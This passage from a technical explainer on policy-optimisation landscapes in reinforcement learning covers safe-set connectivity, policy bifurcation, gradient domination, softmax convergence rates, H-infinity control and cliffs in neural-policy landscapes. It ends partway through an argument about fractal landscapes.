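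In the other test, Andersson and Doherty started the robot close to a known bad local optimum. Four out of five runs converged to it despite large random actions and a long planning horizon. Because the runs started nearby, the result doesn't measure how often a search would reach that optimum on its own. Andersson and Doherty thought the random actions were the most likely reason some runs in the main experiment seemed stuck. Researchers have since changed the form of the policy and the treatment of constraints, as described below, but they still use PPO as a base for new methods.

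### Safe sets in separate pieces

All these searches could try unsafe policies along the way. That is acceptable in a simulator, but the designer may forbid it on a real machine. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires the policy in every training episode to stay within the cost budget. A learner under this rule must start from a safe policy. It can also get stuck in a new way, because the safe set may consist of separate pieces with unsafe policies between them.

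Safety constraints can trap a search even when the controller has only one parameter. *Connectivity Properties of the Set of Stabilizing Static Decentralized Controllers* (Feng and Lavaei, 2020) gives an example with three state variables and a controller that multiplies its measurement by one number, the gain k. The system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out, if k is below about −14.2 or between about −7.03 and −5.88. A learner that starts at k = −6.5, takes small steps and never tries an unstable gain can't reach k = −15, even if that gain would perform much better.

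A longer step would cross the gap, but the learner would first have to establish that it leads to a safe policy. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues published in 2015, does this by assuming a known limit on how fast the safety margin can change with the parameters. If a tested policy has a margin of 3, and the margin changes by at most 10 per unit of parameter, then every policy within 0.3 of it is safe. The learner can test those policies and use their margins to extend the region further. At the edge of a piece of the safe region, the margin shrinks to zero and the expansion stops. The learner can't certify any policy on the far side of the gap because it has never tested one there.

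*GoSafe* (2021) lets the learner reach safe policies that are disconnected from the region it has certified. The learner occasionally tries a policy from outside that region and monitors the run. If the system is about to leave the states from which a known backup policy can keep it safe, the backup takes over. If the run ends without trouble, the learner has found a safe policy, possibly in a new piece of the safe set, and can explore from there. With high probability, the method gets close to the best policy it can reach this way. The best policy overall is within reach only if its runs stay within states that the learner can find to be safe without risking a failure. If a better policy has to pass through states from which no known backup can keep the system safe, a backup always takes over first, and the learner never completes a run with that policy.

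Vignola and colleagues have the learner build a model of how the machine moves. The learner draws many versions of the dynamics consistent with its data, and accepts only policies that stay within the budget in all of them. As data accumulate, the versions become more alike and more policies pass. A policy can pass even if its parameters are far from any the learner has tried, so gaps between pieces matter less in principle. But the data come only from safe runs, which may never visit the situations that a better policy depends on. Vignola and colleagues warn that the permitted set may not grow enough to include the best policy if the learner only pursues promising rewards, so their method also requires runs to be informative. It needs a starting policy that is safe, with a margin, under every version of the dynamics that the designer initially considers possible.

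The number of pieces can be very large. Feng and Lavaei study decentralised control, in which each local controller uses only some of the measurements, as in a power grid. One of their systems is a chain of n state variables in which only the first has damping (friction, in a mechanical system). Each gain affects how two neighbours in the chain act on each other. In their numerical example, each gain must be either below −2 or above 1, independently of the others, so two gains give four pieces and 20 give more than a million.

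In that system every gain appears twice in the controller. In another family, where each gain appears once, the number of pieces is at least the nth Fibonacci number, which is 89 for n = 10 and 10,946 for n = 20. Even if the coefficients are random rather than carefully chosen, the expected number of pieces is at least 1.5ⁿ⁻², or nearly 1,500 for n = 20.

Any stable controller in these sets is the unique optimum for some quadratic objective, so a designer can't rule out a piece without looking at the objective. Without prior knowledge of where the optimum lies, a local search may need exponentially many restarts. Replacing the hard limit with a large penalty doesn't solve this. Feng and Lavaei prove that the penalised problem can still have exponentially many local optima, because every piece keeps at least one of its own. (Penalties that grow gradually during the search are covered in "When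 does reward shaping help, and when does it create new traps?")

Changing the system can help more than changing the penalty. In the example with four pieces, a little extra damping joins them into one. *Escaping Locally Optimal Decentralized Control Polices via Damping* (2019) applies this to a search. On a system with four state variables, 1,000 random starts led to five different local optima. The method then added artificial damping in small steps and optimised again after each step, starting from the previous solution. Once damping reached about 0.2, the inferior solutions had disappeared and every search followed the same solution. The designer still has to remove the damping and follow the solution back to the real system.

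Separate pieces in the set of safe policies are harmless if they are equally good. *Analysis of the Optimization Landscape of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control* (2021) considers linear systems with noisy measurements and controllers that have internal memory. The stable controllers form at most two pieces. If there are two, a change of coordinates turns each into the other, so a learner confined to one piece still has equally good controllers available.

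### An obstacle dead ahead

Sometimes the policy network can't represent any safe policy. In *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) consider a car approaching an obstacle in the middle of the road. The car should pass on the left if it starts on the left, and on the right if it starts on the right. An ordinary network without randomness is continuous, so a small change in the car's position changes the steering only slightly.

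The car's position when it reaches the obstacle is then also a continuous function of its starting position. One start takes the car to the left of the obstacle and another takes it to the right, so some start in between must take it straight into the obstacle. The argument relies only on continuity, so it holds for any training algorithm.

A continuous policy can still be safe if it always passes the obstacle on the same side, although cars that start on the other side then take a needlessly long route. But Zou and colleagues prove that no continuous policy is safe if the possible starting points surround the obstacle and every run has to end in one compact goal area. A continuous policy moves the ring of starting points like a rubber band around a post, and the band can't slide off to one side without passing through the post.

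Training can make the steering change more abruptly near the centre, which narrows the range of fatal starts but never removes it. Tests with random starts are then likely to miss the problem. If the starts were spread evenly over 4 metres and the fatal range were 1 centimetre wide, one run in 400 would end in a collision, and a policy allowed to collide in 1% of runs would count as safe. In Zou and colleagues' simulations, one of the continuous policies appeared to satisfy the constraints during training. They exposed the failure by starting the car at the centre and 1 centimetre to either side. In a test at 0.3 metres per second, a real mobile robot under a continuous policy avoided the obstacle when starting from the sides but hit it when starting from the centre.

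Their solution is a network that outputs several candidate actions and a weight for each. The policy takes the candidate with the largest weight, so the chosen action can jump from left to right while the weights change smoothly. With this policy, the real robot avoided the obstacle from every starting position they tried.

### Crossing the limit during training

The robot that alternated between resting and colliding is an extreme case of a common problem. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes how the multiplier λ lags behind the policy. The multiplier is still small when the policy first exceeds the budget, so the violation continues for a while. By the time the policy is safe again, λ has grown large, and the policy becomes too cautious. The correction is also badly scaled. It equals λ times the cost gradient, so it is largest where the cost is steep and a small step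 would be enough.

Let g(θ) be the amount by which the policy's cost exceeds the budget. If the cost changes at a steady rate nearby, the shortest way back to the limit is a step of length g/‖∇g‖. For an excess of 2, that is a step of 0.2 where the cost has a slope of 10, and a step of 4 where the slope is 0.5. CSPO (Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization) adds a penalty whose gradient produces a fraction α of this step. The effect is to raise the multiplier temporarily to

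λ + α · g(θ) / (‖∇g(θ)‖² + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The extra term disappears as soon as the policy is within the budget, so it doesn't change which policies solve the constrained problem.

The practical version builds on PPO. Belouadah and colleagues report that it returned to safety faster than other multiplier and penalty methods on simulated navigation and locomotion tasks, while preserving much of the reward. Their proof again shows convergence only to a stationary point. For the robot with two parameters, the correction can only reduce the speed, as the fixed penalty did. With suitable step sizes, CSPO should settle near a local optimum of the constrained problem at v = 0.1 with no detour, where the robot stays within its budget by hitting the obstacle slowly and earns a return of 1 instead of 7.6.

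## When do policies with few parameters have no bad local optima?

Some well-studied problems have no bad local optima, because the slope of the landscape is zero only at the best policies. Theorists have proved this for policies that can be written as a table of probabilities or a matrix of gains. The proofs hold only under certain conditions, however, and even without bad local optima, a search can take extremely long to reach a best policy.

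### Gradient domination

Write J(θ) for the return of the policy with parameters θ, and J* for the best possible return. The landscape is gradient dominated if some constant λ satisfies

J* − J(θ) ≤ λ · ‖∇J(θ)‖²

for every θ, where ‖∇J(θ)‖ is the length of the gradient, or the steepness of the landscape at that point. If the steepness is zero, the right-hand side is zero and the policy must be optimal. If the steepness is small, the policy must be nearly optimal. The landscape doesn't have to be concave. It may bend in any way as long as it never levels off below the top.

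Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved such an inequality for a basic problem in control engineering. The system's state x is a list of numbers, such as errors in position and speed, and changes according to xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ. The policy sets the control input uₜ = −Kxₜ, and its parameters are the entries of the matrix K. Each step incurs a penalty of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, a weighted sum of squared errors and squared effort. Engineers minimise the total penalty, so the best policy is at the lowest point of the landscape instead of the highest.

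In the simplest case, x is a single error that stays the same unless the controller acts, so xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ. With uₜ = −kxₜ and a cost of x² + u² per step, a run that starts with an error of 1 costs

C(k) = (1 + k²) / (1 − (1 − k)²)

for k between 0 and 2. Outside that range the error never dies out and the cost is infinite. The lowest cost is about 1.618, at k = 0.618, and the theorem gives λ = 1.17. A search that has reached a slope of 0.1 is therefore within 0.012 of the lowest cost.

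This one-parameter valley is convex, but Fazel and colleagues show that convexity can fail once there are three state variables. Two matrices K can each have a finite cost while the matrix halfway between them makes the system unstable. The inequality still holds, with

λ = ‖Σ_K*‖ / (σ_min(Σ₀)² · σ_min(R))

Here Σ_K* is the sum of xxᵀ over a run under the best controller, Σ₀ is the average of xxᵀ over starting states, and σ_min is a matrix's smallest singular value. If no run ever starts with an error in some direction, σ_min(Σ₀) is zero and the bound is useless. The controller might handle such errors badly without this affecting the gradient. The search must also start from a stable controller, because the cost is infinite for any other. Under these conditions, Fazel and colleagues prove that gradient descent gets as close as desired to the best controller, in a number of steps that grows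 only polynomially with the relevant quantities.

### Tables of probabilities

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, prove a similar result for tasks with finitely many situations and actions. Their simplest policy has one parameter for every pair, namely the probability of taking that action in that situation. The return is not concave in these probabilities, but it satisfies

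J* − J(π) ≤ D/(1 − γ) · G

where γ is the discount factor. G is the largest gain that the gradient at π predicts for a move to any other policy. D compares how much of its time the best policy spends in a situation with how often training runs start there, and takes the largest such ratio. With 100 situations and equally likely starts, D is at most 100. If γ is 0.99, the gap is then at most 10,000 times G.

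The proof starts from an exact formula for the gap:

J* − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d*(s) · Σₐ π*(a | s) · A(s, a)

Here d*(s) is the share of time that the best policy π* spends in situation s. The advantage A(s, a) is how much more the agent earns by taking action a once in situation s and then following π, compared with following π throughout. If π is not optimal, the sum is positive, so some action in some situation has a positive advantage. Making that action more likely raises the return, provided that runs reach the situation. Every situation has its own parameters, so this change need not alter the policy's behaviour anywhere else.

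### Slopes too small to follow

D is infinite if the best policy visits a situation where no training run starts. Agarwal and colleagues give an example with a chain of H + 2 situations. Every run starts at one end, the only reward is at the other, and only one of four actions leads forward. Suppose the policy gives every action a nonzero probability but chooses the forward one less than a quarter of the time in each situation. For H = 1,000, the gradient's length is less than 10⁻¹¹⁹, even though the policy's return is at least 125 below the best policy's.

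A search that estimates the gradient from sampled runs would get exactly zero, because practically no run would reach the reward. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that algorithms designed to explore unfamiliar situations solve the chain in polynomial time.

Starting runs all along the chain makes D finite, but a second difficulty comes from how programs usually represent probabilities. Instead of adjusting them directly, they use the softmax formula

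π(a | s) = exp(θₛ,ₐ) / Σ_b exp(θₛ,b)

which keeps every probability positive and makes them add up to 1. The slope with respect to θₛ,ₐ is then

1/(1 − γ) · d(s) · π(a | s) · A(s, a)

where d(s) is the share of time that the current policy spends in situation s. If an action looks bad early in training, its probability may fall to one in a million. Should it later turn out to be the best action, its slope still contains that factor of one in a million, so its probability recovers very slowly.

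Agarwal and colleagues prove that softmax policy gradient reaches the best policy eventually if runs start in every situation and the steps are small enough. They give no time limit, and they conjectured that the search could be exponentially slow. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, proved that it can be even slower. They constructed tasks with |S| situations and at most three actions in each, on which the method needs at least

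(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

updates to bring the average gap below 0.07. Here η is the step size, and c₁ and c₂ are fixed constants. The search has every advantage: exact gradients, equally likely starts and a policy that initially gives every action the same probability.

The delay builds up along a chain of key situations. The number of updates needed to learn each one is at least roughly the number needed for the one two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if one situation takes 10,000 updates, the ones two, four and six places later take at least about a million, a billion and 30 trillion. The result rules out a general guarantee of fast progress for the plain softmax method, but it doesn't show that ordinary tasks behave this way, because Li and colleagues built these tasks to be difficult.

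The natural policy gradient rescales each step to cancel the factors d(s) and π(a | s), so rare situations and unlikely actions no longer slow the search. Agarwal and colleagues prove that it gets within ε of the best return in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, if the gradients are exact. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is 2,000 updates for any number of situations. Their bound for adjusting the probabilities directly is about 2 × 10¹⁶ updates with 100 situations, four actions and D = 100. Both figures are upper limits, and a real search may finish much sooner.

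### When the agent can't tell situations apart

The argument for tables needs separate parameters for every situation. Suppose an agent takes two steps, each to the left or the right, and can't tell the steps apart. Its policy has one parameter p, the probability of going right, which applies to both steps. Two steps to the right pay 10, two to the left pay 4, and one of each pays nothing, so the return is

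J(p) = 10p² + 4(1 − p)²

The slope is 28p − 8, which is negative below p = 2/7 and positive above it. Any gradient search that starts below 2/7 therefore ends at p = 0 with a return of 4, although p = 1 returns 10. The point p = 0 is a local optimum, since raising p from 0 to 0.1 lowers the return to 3.34. Forcing exploration by keeping p between 0.1 and 0.9 doesn't remove the problem, because a search that starts below 2/7 then stops at 0.1.

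The agent would gain by going right after a first step to the right. But raising p also makes it go right at other times, when it loses more than it gains by doing so.

Now let the agent see its first move. It can use separate probabilities of going right: p on the first step, q_R after a step to the right, and q_L after a step to the left. The return becomes

J = 10 · p · q_R + 4 · (1 − p) · (1 − q_L)

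An agent that always goes left has p = 0 and q_L = 0, and earns 4. The trap has become a plateau, because q_R can rise from 0 to 1 without changing this return. Once q_R is above 0.4, raising p increases the return. The gradient alone won't move q_R, since the slope of the return in q_R is 10p, which is zero here. But if the agent explores by going right first in 10% of runs, the slope is 1, and the search raises q_R and then p. Starting some runs just after a step to the right would also work, and would satisfy the condition that D is finite.

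Extra parameters don't help unless they let the policy use the relevant information. If the agent knows which step it is on but not what it did before, its policy has two parameters, the probabilities p₁ and p₂ of going right at each step, and its return is 10p₁p₂ + 4(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Going left twice is still a local optimum, because raising either probability slightly from zero lowers the return at a rate of 4 per unit. Two agents who each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, have the same landscape.

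Such restrictions are common in practice. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (2026) lists teams of agents that act independently and programs that treat groups of situations as one, and notes that policy gradient methods can run into poor local optima in all of them. In *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021), where the policy had access to only part of the situation and had no memory, five of 15 policy gradient searches ended at the same kind of poor local optimum. A different choice of parameters would not have helped a local search there.

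The search can get stuck even when the restricted set of policies contains the optimal one, as another simple example in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows.

### Controllers with memory

A controller that receives only partial, noisy measurements can compensate by keeping a memory of earlier ones. *No Spurious Local Minima in Full-Order Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) studies this for linear systems with quadratic costs. The landscape has no bad local optima if the controller has as many memory variables as the system has state variables (a full-order controller), but it can have them if the controller has fewer.

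In one of the paper's examples, a controller is the best possible with a single memory variable. Adding a second variable that decays by itself and isn't connected to anything doesn't change the controller's behaviour. But the enlarged controller is no longer a local optimum, because some small change to its parameters now lowers the cost. As in the two-step example, the search escapes because the policy can use more of the past.

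Many of these results rest on a change of variables. Engineers have long known how to rewrite certain control problems as convex ones by adding variables that certify a controller's stability and performance. As with the mixtures of policies in "How do safety constraints trap a search?", a straight line in the rewritten problem leads from any suboptimal controller to a better one, and the certified cost changes at a constant rate along it. In the original parameters, the line becomes a curved path along which the cost falls from the first step, so the slope at the starting point can't be zero.

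Some controllers with memory have no counterpart in the convex problem. *Benign Nonconvex Landscapes in Optimal and Robust Control, Part I* (2023) and *Benign Nonconvex Landscapes in Optimal and Robust Control, Part II* (2024) call these controllers degenerate. The papers' guarantee that zero slope means optimality doesn't cover degenerate controllers. A search might slow down at a degenerate saddle point even if there are no bad local optima.

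The guarantees for actual searches are weaker still. *Policy Gradient Method for LQG Control via Input-Output-History Representation* (2025) notes that the cost need not rise towards infinity as a controller approaches the edge of the permitted set, so an ordinary gradient search may not converge to any stationary point. The paper replaces the controller's memory with a record of recent inputs and outputs, and proves that a search over this form reaches a policy where the cost has nearly zero slope. It does not prove that this policy is nearly optimal.

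### Control against the worst disturbance

H-infinity control measures a controller by its performance under the worst disturbance. The disturbance can push the system in any way over time, within a fixed limit on its total energy, and the objective to minimize is the square root of the largest sum of xᵀQx + uᵀRu that it can cause. Because the worst disturbance can change abruptly with the controller's parameters, the landscape has creases like those in "Why are objectives set by one bad moment hard to climb?"

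A crease has no single gradient, so theorists use a broader definition of a stationary point. A point is Clarke stationary if some weighted average of the gradients around it is zero. The drone policy where the hill climber stopped in that section was on a crease but was not Clarke stationary. The gradients of its two clearances were (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and no weighted average of these is zero.

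If the controller can measure the whole state, every Clarke stationary point of the H-infinity cost is a global optimum. The 2022 survey *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies* reported this result but said the number of samples a search would need was unknown. In *Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Convex Liftings*, Wang and Tang (2026) give a limit on how many evaluations a method that only evaluates costs needs to get within ε of the lowest cost with high probability. The limit grows roughly as d/ε³, where d is the number of parameters, so ten times the accuracy takes about 1,000 times as many evaluations.

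In each round, the method adds a penalty for moving away from the current controller, strong enough to make the local problem convex. It then estimates slopes by comparing the costs of two nearby controllers on opposite sides of the current one. Small steps keep the search among stable controllers with high probability. Wang and Tang assume that evaluations are noise-free, which is realistic for calculations with a known model but not for trials on a real machine.

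Soleymani and Jaillet (2026), in *Algorithmic Optimality Guarantees for Nonsmooth H∞ Output-Feedback Policy Search*, study full-order controllers that receive only some measurements. They consider a bounded set of these controllers whose certificates give their exact cost, and prove that the gap between a controller's cost and the best cost in the set is at most a constant times the length of the shortest averaged gradient. They point out that this doesn't prove that any particular search stays in the set. Their convergence rate also requires an assumption about how abruptly the gradients change.

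They also describe a way to avoid searching the landscape when the system's equations are known. The designer uses a convex test to check whether a given cost level is achievable, and each result halves the range that contains the lowest cost. If the lowest cost is between 512 and 1,024, the designer needs at most 33 tests to find a stable controller whose cost is within 0.001 of it.

Not all related problems have such benign landscapes. *Policy Optimization of Mixed H2/H-infinity Control* (2026) extends the convex rewriting to a design that combines average and worst-case performance. But for finite decision processes with a worst-case objective, *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) gives both counterexamples to the corresponding form of gradient domination and sufficient conditions for it.

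### Mapping the whole landscape

Even when no theorem applies, a designer with few parameters can test every combination of values on a grid. A standard PID controller, for example, has three gains. Trying 20 values for each gives 20³ = 8,000 combinations, which take a little over two hours to simulate at one second per run. This search can't get trapped in a local optimum because it doesn't follow the slope.

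For the robot that had to cross a room, testing a grid of 20 speeds and 20 detours takes 400 runs. The best point on the grid is full speed with a detour of 0.63, which returns 7.47 under both the heavy and the light penalty. A hill climber that starts there and takes small steps nearly reaches the optimum of 7.6. The grid results would also show whether the safe policies form separate regions.

The grid can still miss a good or dangerous region that is narrower than the distance between grid points. If noise makes 100 runs per point necessary, the total rises from 8,000 runs to 800,000. Because the grid includes unsafe policies, the designer normally has to evaluate it in a simulator.

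*Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) notes that policies without memory may perform worse than policies with memory, but need far fewer parameters. This gives designers a reason to accept a restricted policy despite its local optima, because the number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with 20 values each have about 10 trillion combinations, which would take about 325,000 years to test at one second per run. Testing only three values per parameter reduces this to 59,049 runs, but leaves most of the landscape unexplored.

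## What do the landscapes of neural network policies look like?

Even a small policy network has thousands of parameters, too many to test on a grid, so researchers look at slices of its landscape. They take a trained policy, choose one or two directions in parameter space, and measure the return at regular intervals along them.

### Drawing a slice

Let θ be the parameters of a trained policy, and let d and e be two directions, each a list with one number per parameter. A slice shows the returns of the policies with parameters θ + xd + ye for a grid of values of x and y, with the trained policy in the middle.

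The usual choice is two random directions, but their scale needs care. In a common type of network (ReLU), an engineer can multiply everything that feeds into a unit by ten, divide the weights that lead out of it by ten, and get exactly the same behaviour. A change of 0.1 to an incoming weight then has only a tenth of its former effect, so the same policy can look robust or fragile depending on how the network happens to scale its weights. Filter normalisation, which Hao Li and others introduced for image classifiers in 2018, corrects for this by rescaling each part of the random direction:

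dᵢⱼ ← dᵢⱼ / ‖dᵢⱼ‖ · ‖θᵢⱼ‖

Here θᵢⱼ contains the weights of unit j in layer i, and dᵢⱼ is the matching part of the direction. At x = 1, the change to each unit's weights has the same norm as the weights.

A slice through the landscape along a random direction can miss nearby features such as cliffs. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance, so a step of length 1 typically moves only about 0.014 along the chosen direction. If a straight cliff edge lies 0.04 ahead in the direction of the gradient, a typical random line has to run for almost 3 units to reach it.

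Slices can also make a saddle point look like a local optimum. Suppose the landscape curves upwards in ten of 5,000 perpendicular directions and downwards, equally strongly, in the other 4,990. Almost every random slice through that point will show a peak. A valley between two peaks in a slice is also weak evidence that the peaks are separated, because a path through other dimensions may avoid it.

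Subject to that caution, slices around trained networks often look benign. Hämäläinen and colleagues plotted these slices for four simulated robots trained with PPO and with soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that also learns from stored past runs. The optima looked almost spherical, with far fewer competing peaks than in the landscapes for raw sequences of torques. But *Learning Task-Agnostic Action Spaces for Movement Optimization* (2020) shows some false optima in slices around a PPO policy for slow walking, and fewer of them when the policy acts through a low-level controller.

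### Cliffs along the gradient

The broadest survey is *Cliff Diving*, by Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022). They trained PPO agents in 27 environments: five simple control tasks, ten simulated robots and 12 Atari games. Most of their slices have 31 × 31 points with 200,000 time steps of simulation at each, which comes to more than 190 million steps per slice.

Easy tasks had broad peaks, which often filled the whole plot in the simple control tasks. Games with sparse rewards, where most actions earn nothing, had surfaces with plateaus in some places and spikes in others. The slice for Private Eye, for example, contained a large area of zero return and a distant peak with much higher returns.

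In three of the sparse-reward games, Montezuma's Revenge, Solaris and Venture, the slices showed higher spikes close to the trained policy, which would suggest that training had stopped at a local optimum. But the standard error of the measured returns averaged 65% of the mean in Montezuma's Revenge, 32% in Venture and 21% in Solaris, so some of those spikes may be noise.

Random directions show little of the path that training takes, so Sullivan and colleagues also measured the return along the gradient, which they estimated from a million time steps, at checkpoints spread evenly over training. In almost every environment they found occasional cliffs, where the return held steady or rose over a short distance and then dropped sharply. The return usually changed much less abruptly along random directions.

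Whether a drop looks like a cliff depends on the scale of the axis, so the researchers tested whether the cliffs affected training. They picked 12 checkpoints where the return fell by at least half within a distance of 0.04 along the gradient, and 12 where it didn't. The fall also had to cover at least a quarter of the range of returns in that plot, to rule out most noise. From each checkpoint they trained briefly with PPO and with A2C, an older policy gradient method that doesn't limit how far the policy changes. They tried eight combinations of step size and batch size.

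A2C's return fell at the cliffs with all eight combinations, by 0.3% to 8.5% on average. At the other checkpoints, it rose with seven of the eight, by up to 4.4%. PPO's average change was at most 0.4% in either direction. A2C's drops in return indicate that the cliffs are real and that a search can fall off them. The cliffs are not local optima, since the return often rises over the first part of the step.

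Sullivan and colleagues take the comparison as support for the popular idea that PPO works well because it avoids cliffs. But PPO also gained almost nothing at the ordinary checkpoints, so it may have avoided the cliffs because its policy hardly moved. The researchers call the comparison preliminary, and because some of their settings weren't well tuned, it doesn't show how often cliffs disrupt normal training.

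*Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) points to curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, as an explanation for why cliffs would lie along the gradient in particular. Suppose a step of length x along the gradient changes the return by x − cx²/2, where c is the curvature. With c = 1, the return rises until x = 1. With c = 100, it peaks at x = 0.01, is back to its starting value at x = 0.02, and is 0.4 below that value at x = 0.1.

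The paper examined PPO and SAC on 12 tasks and found that a few directions were far more curved than the rest. PPO's networks had about 5,000 parameters, so a random direction would have about 2% of its squared length in the 100 most curved directions. The gradient had considerably more. It therefore tends to point towards the most curved directions, which random slices mostly miss. The paper calls this only a "likely explanation" because it measured the curvature of the function that training optimises, not of the return itself.

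### A substitute for the return

PPO and its predecessor TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) don't climb the return directly. They collect runs with the current policy π_old and then use those runs to improve a surrogate objective:

L(θ) = E[ π_θ(a | s) / π_old(a | s) · A(s, a) ]

The average is over the situations and actions in the collected runs, and A(s, a) is the estimated advantage of action a in situation s. If an action with an advantage of 2 becomes 1.5 times as likely, its contribution rises from 2 to 3. The formula doesn't account for the new situations the changed policy will reach. If the advantages are exact, the surrogate and the return have the same slope at the old policy, but they can diverge as the policy moves away from it.

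Ilyas and colleagues plotted the landscapes of the surrogate objective and the true return for a simulated humanoid. Early in training, the two roughly agreed. Later, with the usual 2,000 or so pairs of situation and action per update, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the true return. With a million pairs, the surrogate matched the true return much better along TRPO's steps, so the earlier mismatch was largely due to noise. PPO's steps still led to lower returns, so more data evidently doesn't fix the problem there.

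The advantages were also unreliable because they depend on a second network that predicts returns, and on a simulated walker that network's predictions were off by about 50%. A search that stalls on the surrogate may be at a policy from which the return could still rise, since none of these problems is a local optimum or a cliff in the return itself.

### Policies on the edge of failure

A policy can score well even when a small change to its parameters would sharply lower its return. In the experiments of *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023), the robot always started in the same position, and neither the simulator nor the policy was random, so each set of parameters had exactly one return. The only randomness was in the training update, which depends on a randomly drawn batch of data.

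For each simulated robot, Rahn and colleagues trained policies with PPO, SAC and TD3, another method that learns from stored runs. They took ten policies from each of 20 training runs per method, 600 in total. They updated each policy 1,000 times, starting from its original parameters each time, and measured the return after each update. A policy's left-tail probability is the share of these updates that leave its return below half the most common return.

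Policies with similar average returns differed widely in left-tail probability. Suppose one policy returns 3,000 after every update, while another returns 3,300 after 90% of updates and 300 after the rest. Both average 3,000, but the second has a left-tail probability of 10%, which is about the highest that many real policies reached. Two policies for a one-legged hopping robot show how this difference can appear in movement. One had an upright gait that was stable but could be slower, while the other leaned into a curved gait that was sometimes faster but more likely to fail.

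Rahn and colleagues paired successful and failing runs from the same neighbourhood of a policy and found that the failures were sudden. The two runs usually earned reward at almost the same rate until the failing robot made a misstep. The two-legged walker then fell, which ended its run. Another robot, the half-cheetah, got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered. These drops form cliffs in the landscape, very close to the policy and in several directions. They can't be sampling noise, because repeating a run with the same parameters gives the same result.

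Rahn and colleagues measured the return along straight lines between the parameters of pairs of policies. The return often fell below a tenth of the lower endpoint's return when the policies came from different training runs, but almost never when they came from the same run, even if hundreds of thousands of updates separated them. These drops suggest separate peaks, but they don't prove that either policy is a local optimum. Reordering a network's hidden units changes its parameters without changing its behaviour, so there can be a valley even between two copies of one policy whose units are ordered differently.

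An ordinary evaluation scores a single set of parameters, so it can't show whether a small change to them would make the policy fail. This is a safety problem if a robot keeps learning after deployment, since a policy that passed every test could fail after its next update. Testing a sample of updates can also miss the problem. If 1% of updates cause a failure, a test of 20 updates has an 82% chance of finding no failures.

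Rahn and colleagues suspect that such policies also cope badly with other small changes, such as the move from a simulator to a real robot, though they didn't test this. They advise against simply deploying the last policy of a training run. The search method may matter too. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) reports that the neighbourhoods of ES policies are 2.2 to 5.7 times as wide as those of PPO policies, depending on the thresholds ("Do more parameters make local optima less of a problem?").

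Imitating a policy doesn't reliably preserve its stability. Rahn and colleagues trained new networks to copy the actions of TD3 policies. The copies earned similar returns and were, on average, about as fragile as the originals. But for the walker, a copy's left-tail probability correlated only weakly with its original's (0.22). A policy's fragility therefore depends partly on how the network encodes the behaviour.

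### Making policies more stable

The absence of valleys within a training run suggests that a search can move from a fragile policy to a stable one without losing return on the way. Rahn and colleagues tried this by screening each proposed update. Their program simulates many possible next updates from both the old and the new policy, compares the average of the worst outcomes (CVaR) for each, and rejects the proposed update if the new policy is clearly worse. Within 40 gradient steps, this reduced the left-tail probability more than ordinary training did. They didn't minimise the left-tail probability directly because it is also low for a policy that earns almost nothing, whose return can't fall much further.

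Screening requires many extra runs for every update. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) look for a signal that takes less computation. PPO normally uses a network called a critic to predict the average return from each situation. They replace this critic with one that predicts 51 quantiles of the return, then subtract a penalty from the advantage based on either the skewness of the predicted distribution (how lopsided it is) or its kurtosis (how much extreme values contribute to its spread).

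The table gives the standard deviation of the return after a single update, averaged over ten training runs. Agreement is the correlation between the critic's predictions and the actual returns after updates to an ordinary PPO policy.

| Robot | Agreement | PPO | PPO with screening | New critic, no penalty | Kurtosis penalty | Skewness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.49 | 106 | 89 | 94 | 77 | 98 |
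| Half-cheetah | 0.74 | 265 | 370 | 313 | 413 | 288 |
| Hopper | 0.50 | 234 | 207 | 234 | 58 | 142 |
| Walker | 0.20 | 799 | 643 | 1,246 | 196 | 227 |

The kurtosis penalty reduced the spread by about 75% for the hopper and the walker and kept their returns competitive, but it increased the spread by 56% for the half-cheetah. Jabs and colleagues propose that the penalty helps when the critic tracks the returns poorly. This fits the results for the half-cheetah and the walker, but not those for the ant and the hopper. The critic tracks the returns almost equally well for those two, yet the penalty helped one far more than the other.

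A smaller spread also doesn't necessarily mean fewer failures, because standard deviation counts unusually good results as well as bad ones. As printed, the formula for the skewness penalty subtracts signed skewness. A long tail of low returns has negative skewness, so subtracting it would raise the advantage instead of lowering it.

### When the return has no gradient

A single training update is already a small change, but the roughness can continue at much smaller scales. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, show how this can leave the return without a gradient. Their argument is for policies without randomness and runs that never end:

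1. A tiny change to the policy or to the starting state puts the system a distance δ from where it would have been.
2. In an unstable or chaotic system this gap grows, and after t steps it is about δe^(λt). The growth rate λ is called the maximal Lyapunov exponent.
3. Discounting multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, so the gap changes the return by an amount roughly proportional to δ(γe^λ)ᵗ at that step.
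4. If γe^λ is below 1, discounting wins. The effects add up to at most a fixed multiple of δ, and the landscape has limited steepness.
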